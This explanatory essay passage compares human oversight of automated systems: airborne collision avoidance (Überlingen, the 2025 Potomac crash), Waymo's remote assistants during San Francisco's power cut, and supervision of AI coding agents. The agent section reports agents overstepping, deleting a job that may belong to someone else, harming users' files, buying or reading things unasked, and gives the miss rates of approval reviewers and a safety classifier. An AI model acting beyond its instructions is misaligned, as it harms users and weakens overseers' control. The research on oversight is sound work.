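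The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but it might still have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided, so it would have passed roughly that far below. Both crews would probably have survived if they had both followed TCAS. They died because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, and both instructions were to descend.

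TCAS could reverse its instructions when a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two planes were descending almost together, so they never met this condition. A later version of TCAS improved the reversal logic.

### Ambiguous rules

The Tupolev crew's decision was easier to defend under the rules of 2002 than it would be now. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, told captains to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Its clearest warning against manoeuvring opposite to TCAS was in a volume of mostly technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could mean the controller had priority.

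The Tupolev's manual described following controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres opposite to those TCAS instructed. The crew had studied the system in a classroom but never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had, though their exercises didn't include a controller contradicting TCAS.

There had been warnings before the Überlingen collision. In *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, James Albright (2012) describes a near miss over Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller gave one of two airliners an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. The aircraft, carrying 677 people between them, missed each other by about 35 feet. John Law of Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, was preparing a safety bulletin when the Überlingen collision happened. In *ACAS Bulletin 1*,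 Law (2002) describes another case of a controller contradicting TCAS and urges all crews to follow the system.

### Why the machine comes first

In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after the TCAS instruction. ICAO has since adopted this rule. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path. The crew returns to the controller's instructions when TCAS announces "clear of conflict", so TCAS has priority only briefly.

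The main reason for the rule is coordination. At Überlingen, both crews in effect followed the controller if he gave an instruction, and TCAS otherwise. The controller spoke only to the Tupolev, which descended, and the Boeing's crew had only TCAS's instruction. Putting the controller first works only if he instructs both aircraft in time, or if neither has TCAS. If TCAS comes first, the crews don't need him to coordinate them, because the two units have already set opposite directions.

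Pilots also have very little time. The Boeing's pilot began to respond within about two seconds but needed another 12 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. BFU argues that pilots who stop to check an instruction with the controller could use up the time they need to avoid the collision. Looking out of the window doesn't help much either, because at night, with aircraft closing at 710 knots, pilots cannot reliably judge another plane's height or distance until the last few seconds.

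The controller's information is also slower. TCAS updates its calculation every second, whereas controllers' radar can take several seconds to refresh. The Zurich controller's screen did not show the TCAS instructions, so he depended on the crews to report them by radio. The Boeing's pilots reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, partly because other messages occupied the frequency. BFU recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

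Pilots may refuse a TCAS instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about hitting the ground or stalling take priority. US guidance from 2001 also let a crew decline if it had definitely seen the other aircraft and could stay clear of it. But under the procedure BFU proposed, even a crew with a good reason to refuse must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the instruction. A judge at a bail hearing has much more discretion, and can order detention when the recommendation is release.

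### ACAS X and the cost of a needless alarm

A machine that pilots must obey immediately should not give unnecessary instructions. TCAS sometimes gives them, for example when one aircraft is climbing quickly towards another but is about to level off safely 1,000 feet below. Pilots and controllers often regard these as nuisance alerts, and frequent ones could make crews slower to respond to real danger.

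TCAS applies fixed rules about distance, height and time. Its successor, ACAS X, weighs the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of an alarm. Its designers assign a very high penalty to a near-collision, a small penalty to each alarm, and further penalties to changing an instruction once the crew has begun to follow it. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach through a huge number of possible situations, allowing for uncertainty about how both aircraft will move. For each situation, it calculates the expected penalty for every possible instruction and for waiting. The aircraft carries the results in a table, and the system selects the option with the lowest expected penalty.

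In simplified form, this is the escalation rule again, with an alarm in place of a review. Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alarm carries a penalty of 10. If an instruction would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, it lowers the expected penalty from 50 points to 20, including the alarm. If it would cut the risk from 0.05% to 0.01%, it raises the expected penalty from 5 points to 11, so the system should not issue it. The full calculation also includes timing. Waiting another second may show that the aircraft will miss each other anyway, but it leaves less time to act if they won't.

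Engineers validate the design by running TCAS and ACAS X through the same simulated encounters, based on real traffic, and comparing the results. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studies in which the airliner version of ACAS X improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%. Engineers have also flown prototypes to check whether the equipment works with real sensors and aircraft. But flight tests can't include enough dangerous encounters to measure a collision rate, so the safety estimate depends mainly on simulation and its assumptions about pilots. A simulation in which crews always obey the system would leave out mistakes like the Tupolev crew's.

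Airlines have been slow to benefit. Engineers completed the standard for the airliner version in 2018, but Boeing and Airbus would not install it until Europe recognised it, which it did only in March 2025. When the NTSB published its report in January 2026, no airline was using it and no regulation required airlines to switch from TCAS.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an airliner landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter about 280 feet above the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The airliner's TCAS had detected the helicopter and announced "traffic, traffic" 19 seconds earlier. It gave no instruction to climb because TCAS gives none to a descending aircraft below about 900 feet.

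Below about 1,100 feet, TCAS blocks instructions to descend because they could cause a crash. The wider ban on low-altitude instructions was meant to prevent nuisance alerts. Early equipment could not distinguish parked aircraft from flying ones, so planes waiting to take off triggered instructions in planes coming in to land. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but regulators never lowered the ban's altitude limit.

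The pilots had been trained not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic warning alone. They were also busy with a difficult turn onto the runway in the dark, and the NTSB thinks they probably did not have time for a focused search. They noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

The controller and the helicopter crew also failed to keep the aircraft apart. An alert on the controller's display began 26 seconds before the collision. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots briefly pressed the transmit button and blocked that instruction. The instructor on the helicopter said they had the aircraft in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it. The helicopter had no built-in collision avoidance system.

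The NTSB treated the limits of the warning systems as a contributing factor. The causes it identified included the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to act on evidence of the danger, and the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. A better cockpit warning might have prevented this collision, but the route would still have been unsafe.

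Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment and counted how often the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Allowing TCAS to give instructions down to 300 feet reduced the risk of such a near-collision by more than 65%. ACAS X with the same lower limit reduced it by more than 90%. With its current limit, ACAS X would have warned the airliner's crew about eight seconds earlier but still would not have told them to climb. The NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) adds that a helicopter version of ACAS X, still in development, reduced the risk by more than 50% without any change to the airliner's TCAS.

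These results are a good reason to reconsider the limit, but they come from replaying one encounter with small variations, so they don't show how many needless instructions a lower limit would cause. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically an average of 390 times a month, nearly always without a collision. If many of those encounters triggered an instruction, crews would have to abandon landings unnecessarily. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA study whether a lower limit is safe, and require it only if it is.

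TCAS gave the pilots no instruction before the collision, so the accident is not evidence against giving TCAS priority over controllers. The airline trained its crews to follow TCAS even when a controller's instruction conflicted with it, and the NTSB thinks this crew would probably have done so.

### Would the same rule work elsewhere?

The argument for obeying TCAS holds even if the controller's judgement is sometimes better, because two crews who can't consult each other need opposite instructions and need to know that the other will comply. At Überlingen, either TCAS or the controller could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. Decisions about bail, benefits and treatment rarely depend on this kind of coordination. A judge who departs from a risk score may make a mistake, but that doesn't make another judge's correct decision dangerous.

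Those decisions also allow more time than a collision warning does. A screening programme can ask another radiologist to settle a disagreement, and a benefits agency can wait for payslips. Some treatment decisions are urgent, but renewing a long-term prescription usually isn't. A bail hearing may last only a few minutes, but courts could schedule a longer one, while nobody can extend the time available to two converging aircraft.

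A pilot told to climb seldom knows anything decisive that TCAS has missed, and the most important cases are covered by the exception that lets pilots disregard an instruction that would endanger the aircraft. A benefit claimant often does know something the software has missed, such as the weeks in which they earned their money. A patient may know about a new diagnosis that isn't in the pharmacy's records. Requiring officials or doctors to obey the software would stop them acting on the information that makes their review useful.

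Everyone on board both aircraft also wants to avoid a collision, and a needless climb usually does little harm. Jailing someone unnecessarily or demanding money they don't owe seriously harms a person who may get nothing in return. Engineers can also simulate what two aircraft would have done without an instruction, but a court cannot simulate what a detained defendant would have done if released. It is therefore much harder to show that a bail algorithm should have the final say, even though the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city outperformed most judges.

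## Driverless taxis: remote staff who help when the car is unsure

A driverless taxi has no driver to act on a collision warning, as a pilot can, so its software has to make every decision that needs a quick reaction. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had more than 3,000 driverless taxis in six US cities in February 2026. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a person in an office, possibly on another continent. That person only gives advice, which the car can reject.

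The arrangement works as long as few cars need help at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's cars were driving where the traffic lights were out, and the company's staff could not respond to requests for help fast enough.

### Where the car may drive and who may help it

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its engineers designed it to drive itself, including the area, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. A company might design a car for city streets in light rain but not for freeways or snow. If the car cannot or should not continue a trip, it has to reach what the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Express Terms* (2026), call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

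Even inside its domain, a car will meet situations that its designers did not fully anticipate, and remote staff can help with these. California's rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice while the software keeps driving. A half-second connection delay could be dangerous when someone is driving remotely, but it matters much less when an assistant is answering a question about a parked lorry.

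Companies give their remote staff different amounts of control over the vehicle. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked several companies about these staff. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets its staff take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour, to move a car out of a bad position. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but at that time had never used it outside training.

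Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, doubts that the distinction is as clear as Waymo suggests. He points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car can be "in charge" of driving while a person still does part of it. Someone who draws a path for the car to follow is doing something close to steering, even if the car checks the path first. If the path is dangerous, it could matter legally whether that person was a driver.

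### What Waymo's cars ask

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of traffic cones. The car sends a remote agent a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. Before answering, the agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D picture of what the software has detected. In harder cases, the agent can request a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle. Agents also do simpler jobs, such as checking whether a car is empty or needs cleaning.

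The car checks the advice against its sensor data. In its reply to Markey, Waymo mentions a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Waymo does not rely on agents to prevent collisions, because an answer usually takes several seconds.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Each question goes to an available agent with the right training, who then returns to the pool. Agents do not watch particular cars. About half of them work in the Philippines, but only a specialist team in the United States deals with crashes and the police.

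Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before an agent replies. If no answer comes, what the car does depends on the reason. A car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic light waits until an agent responds. A long queue doesn't break the connection, so the car may stay where it is.

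Help usually starts with a request from the car, so a car that misreads a scene without registering any uncertainty will not request it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) argued that a shooting in Austin, Texas, exposed the limits of this system when a car or the public needs urgent intervention.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

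Some traffic lights had gone out by noon, but Waymo noticed no serious problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for help rose far above normal, and remote staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions where the lights were out, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or recalling them to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car. Some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the figure overstates the effect of the dark lights. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

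Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The software could therefore handle most of these junctions, and the main weakness was the queue for human confirmation. Koopman gave Fortune (2025) the same diagnosis, calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a third delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency thinks its count is too low because staff were too busy with the emergency to record everything.

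Emergency dispatchers had a telephone line to Waymo for such situations, but it was overloaded too. They made 31 calls, which averaged five minutes and were spent mostly on hold; one lasted 53 minutes. Reports of stranded cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, because suspending the service did not immediately clear the streets.

Six months earlier, during a smaller emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called the same line five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

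### Why normal staffing fails in an emergency

A company can serve a large fleet with a small remote staff because cars usually need help at different times. Suppose, using illustrative figures rather than Waymo's, that 1,000 cars are on the road and each request takes an agent one minute.

| How often each car needs help | Agents busy on average |
|---|---|
| Every 10 hours | 1.7 |
| Every hour | 17 |
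| Every 10 minutes | 100 |

If each request takes an agent one minute, the average number of agents busy at once is the number of cars divided by the minutes between each car's requests. For 1,000 cars that each make one request every 10 hours, that is 1,000 ÷ 600, or about 1.7. If the requests are independent, five agents would be enough more than 99% of the time, and the company would seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

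During a power cut, the requests are no longer independent, because every car nearby meets dark traffic lights at once. If each car then needs help every 10 minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute at first, and the same five agents can answer only 5 of them. Cars stop moving and send no new requests while they wait, so after half an hour more than 900 of the 1,000 cars would be standing still. If the power cut continued, a car would eventually wait about three hours for one minute of help.

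Hiring 100 agents would solve the problem in this example, but about 98 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. A company could train other employees to help in emergencies, though they might not arrive in time if the same disaster affected them. It could also withdraw cars before the queue grows, but it would have to monitor the number of requests across the whole fleet, because each car's request looks routine on its own.

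Clearing the queue can be complicated even with enough staff. According to an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. An agent who answers the first request in the queue may be helping a car that can't move until another one does. Staff may therefore need to decide which cars to free first, which the usual system of separate questions and answers doesn't cover.

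### Asking fewer questions

Waymo has made two main changes since the power cut. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an alert, so that staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests for confirmation.

The alert has little obvious downside, but the second change shifts decisions from people to the software. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. The confirmations added delay and little safety if agents almost always told the cars to go ahead. But if agents sometimes stopped a car from driving into danger, Waymo needs evidence that the software would now make the right decision by itself.

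Markey asked how often Waymo's cars request help and how often the remote agent's answer changes what they do. Waymo declined to give figures, saying they would reveal trade secrets, so outsiders cannot easily judge this. A regulator could examine the agents' answers in confidence, especially those telling the car not to proceed.

The escalation rule suggests that how often a car should ask for help depends on conditions. On a normal day, a review takes a few seconds of an agent's time, but in the power cut it could delay an ambulance by 40 minutes. A car should therefore be more willing to cross a dark junction alone when the queue is long, provided it can do so safely. If it cannot, it should use the remaining time to get out of the way.

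A car that acts alone can also cause serious harm. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo. The Cruise car stopped, but then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. After a crash, it may be worth blocking a lane while the car waits for a person to look at the scene.

### What the crash average leaves out

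Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 90% fewer fatal or serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo made the comparison itself, and human drivers in the same city may use different streets or drive at different hours. The human average also includes people who are drunk or exhausted, so it does not show how the cars compare with a careful driver. These flaws would have to be large to erase a tenfold difference, but there is less evidence about deaths. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, or roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, we would expect only one or two deaths in 127 million miles. Even if there had been none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4 per 100 million miles, twice the national average.

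The result is also becoming outdated. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so it has probably driven over 127 million more miles since February, a period that includes its recent problems on freeways.

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous mistakes that don't cause a crash. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and stop signs extended. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that by late January the Austin school district had recorded 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing such buses, none involving a collision. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine cases since May 2025.

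Waymo replied that its cars are safer around school buses than people are, and noted that human drivers in Austin had illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Those totals can't be compared directly because there are far more human drivers. Waymo's 23 violations in half a school year would be about 46 in a full one. Its rate would be lower than the human rate only if its cars made up more than about one in 220 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. That share would have to be higher if human violations have fallen, as the district reports.

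The first repair did not solve the problem. Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025 and issued a formal recall in December, but Austin recorded at least four more violations by late January. In November 2026 federal regulators opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulators' finding that most of the incidents happened after the repair date.

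In at least one case, a person made the decisive mistake. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises early findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

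The car could reject advice, but that did not help here because it had asked about something it could not determine itself. It can refuse a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. To make up for a wrong answer about a school bus, it would need either to recognise the signals better or to have a rule to wait until a second agent agreed. Asking a second agent would double the work for such questions, but school buses are rare enough and the children vulnerable enough to make that reasonable.

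Flooded roads have also caused repeated trouble. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes a recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026, after a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo updated the software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, cars in San Francisco instead stopped at flooded junctions and blocked traffic.

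The same month, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after problems with closed lanes and construction zones. In one incident, a Waymo tried to drive past a police car that was weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued another recall, which also covers junctions where police direct traffic. Taking the cars off freeways narrows their operational design domain while engineers look for a solution. Austin's school district had asked for a much smaller restriction, that Waymo stay off the roads while school buses were running, but the company refused.

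### When a safety driver has to take over

A person in the driver's seat would have seen the bus's flashing lights directly. Companies developing driverless cars first test them with a safety driver in that seat, who has to watch both the road and the software and take over immediately if something goes wrong. California requires at least 50,000 miles of this testing before a company can test an ordinary-sized car without a safety driver.

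Safety drivers find it harder to stay attentive as the software improves, because they have less to do. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted where she was going. The safety driver had been looking at a phone until about a second before the collision. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. The NTSB also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent their complacency.

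Even willing drivers can need a long time to take over. In a simulator experiment that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, 26 people took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car when it asked them to, without any emergency. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers about half a mile in 26 seconds. Some of the slower drivers may have taken their time because nothing was urgent, but the range shows that designers cannot count on everyone to respond quickly.

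Remote assistance avoids this sudden handover. The agent receives a specific question, often from a car that has already stopped, and doesn't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. But nobody can intervene if the software makes a mistake at speed.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how the car and remote staff divide the work. On 23 January 2026 a child ran into the road near a school from behind a double-parked car. A Waymo braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her, and she suffered minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. No remote driver could have reacted in time to prevent the collision. Waymo estimates, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. This assumes the same approach speed, but a cautious driver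 might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time. Federal regulators are examining how the car should behave near schools.

### California's rules for remote staff

The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the requirements for remote staff in the rules California adopted that April. Remote assistants need a valid driving licence, which may come from another country, and training for their tasks. They must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency services. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have no penalty points for negligent driving. Among remote drivers, only those of heavy trucks have limits on their working hours.

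Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and whoever answers must know the car's situation. Waymo would have broken this rule repeatedly during the power cut. But the limit doesn't cover the cars' own requests for advice, so a company could comply while hundreds of cars waited. Answering an official's call also doesn't by itself get a car moved.

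Officials can now send an electronic message that closes an area to driverless cars. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving one. Because one message covers many cars, this suits a large emergency better than separate phone calls. However, a car waiting for confirmation at a dark junction, or stuck behind another robotaxi, may not be able to leave.

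Companies must also report each time a car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. They must state how long the car was there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company were stuck at the same time. This requirement does not cover most of the long stops in San Francisco, because the car drove on by itself in more than 96% of them. A company would not have to report a car that blocked an ambulance for 10 minutes and then drove on by itself.

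The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather. Previously its only formal options were to suspend or revoke the permit, so when Cruise's cars repeatedly blocked traffic in 2023, the department had to get Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. These partial restrictions make it easier to act early, before a company has caused enough harm to justify shutting it down.

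San Francisco wants the state to go further and require emergency plans that companies test with local agencies, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. A company could provide some of that proof by simulating several hundred simultaneous requests and measuring how long its actual staff take to answer them. It should repeat the test with one office offline and part of the mobile network down, since an earthquake could cut the cars off from remote staff.

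## AI agents in office and software work: approving each step or supervising the whole

An AI agent is software, unlike the remote staff Waymo calls agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines it as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The user sets a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program or paying this month's bills, and the agent chooses the steps.

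A bail score or a mammogram score informs one decision about one case, but an agent may make hundreds of decisions during a single task. Most, such as which file to open first, hardly matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, make up only 0.8% of agents' actions. At that rate, a 300-action task would include two or three irreversible actions, and a supervisor would have to spot them among the rest.

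Agents also fill gaps in their instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have been a colleague's.

### Three ways to supervise the same payments

Suppose a company's agent handles 1,000 supplier invoices a month and takes six actions on each, from reading the invoice and finding the matching order to scheduling the payment. One invoice is correct. Another is a duplicate that the supplier sent by mistake. A third is genuine, but a fraudster posing as the supplier has emailed the company new bank details. The company could supervise the agent in three ways:

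| | A person approves every action | A person sees only low-confidence or high-value actions | A person monitors the whole and can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct invoice | The agent pays after six approvals | The agent usually pays without review | The agent pays without review |
| Duplicate | The reviewer may notice if the screen shows the earlier payment | The agent may pay, because the invoice matches a real order | Staff find it in the accounts later and ask for a refund |
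| Changed bank details | The reviewer sees the change but can't tell who requested it | The agent may make the change with high confidence | Staff find out when the real supplier complains |

A person who approves every action handles 6,000 requests a month, which takes 50 hours at 30 seconds each. Reviewing only exceptions takes much less time. ApprovalMax's *AI agents in finance* cites the research firm Ardent Partners' figure that 18.4% of invoices are exceptions. If the agent escalated the same share, a person would review 184 of 1,000 invoices a month.

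The duplicate can get through even when a person approves each step. All six requests look correct, because the supplier, the order and the amount are real. The approver can spot the error only by comparing the payment with one from two weeks earlier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an approver has to keep track of the agent's goal, its plan and everything it has already done, and that current interfaces are not designed to support this.

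The agent's confidence doesn't help with the changed bank details, because it may have read the email perfectly and still not know who sent it. A reviewer can't tell from the email either, and has to phone the supplier on a number the company already had. The company should therefore send every change of bank details to a person, whatever the amount and however confident the agent is.

The escalation rule shows why a duplicate doesn't need the same treatment. Suppose 2% of invoices are duplicates, 2% of requests to change bank details are fraudulent, and a person's check costs £10 in either case. If the supplier refunds a duplicate, the company loses perhaps £30 in staff time, so the expected loss is 60p per invoice, far less than the cost of a check. A fraud might cost £20,000, which makes the expected loss £400 per request. Even if the phone call misses one fraud in ten, checking reduces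 the expected cost to £50, including the call. The company can leave the search for duplicates to software, which can compare invoices with past payments for almost nothing.

### How programmers supervise a coding agent

The most detailed data on how people supervise agents come from programming. Anthropic analysed 998,481 actions by agents running on its models, and about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its agent for writing software. The data cover late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code by default asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users could instead approve everything automatically.

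| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops, typically about 45 seconds. In the figures for automatic approval, new users had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had about 750. The 5% interruption rate is for people with around 10 sessions.

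Anthropic's explanation is that as people gain experience, they stop approving individual steps and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, for example, an engineer who uses Claude Code says he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He goes back to reviewing each item himself when the work affects other teams.

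The figures are weaker evidence of careful monitoring than they may seem. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* took the more sceptical view that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so those who stop approving steps will need to interrupt more even if they are no more attentive. Users supplied missing information or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

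The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The study tracked people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication in February averaged about five a day. The study also did not measure how many harmful actions each group let through, which an employer would most want to know.

Among the agents that customers had built, the share of actions with some human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used Claude to classify these actions and found that Claude sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures are probably lower.

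Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, and to get approval for an action in only 11%. Like a driverless car, it can ask for help only with problems it detects.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic initially reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

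An approval rate this high could mean that the agent nearly always proposes something sensible, or that people have stopped reading. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who stopped all 10 would approve 99% of the requests, only one percentage point less than someone who clicked "yes" every time and stopped none.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may read a plan more carefully because it covers the whole task in terms they understand. But they also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring another approach.

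In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. A second AI model that reviewed the agent's actions blocked the same commands 89% of the time.

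The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee whose files were at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study while making the automated check the default. Even so, these problems would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%.

Poorly worded approval requests make a reviewer's job harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 31 of them, the request displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. All the reports involve harm, so they don't show how often either problem leads to it.

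If people approve out of fatigue, their past approvals are also a poor guide to what they want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A clerk who has approved ten payments to a supplier has not necessarily agreed to let the agent make the eleventh alone.

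Under Claude Code's new default, the agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without asking, since programmers can review and undo such edits. The second model checks riskier actions. If it blocks one, the agent looks for another way to do the task, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides instead. In an earlier test, the second model missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

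### Asking people less often

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three arrangements on 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

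| | The person approves every action | A model decides what to escalate | The person sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

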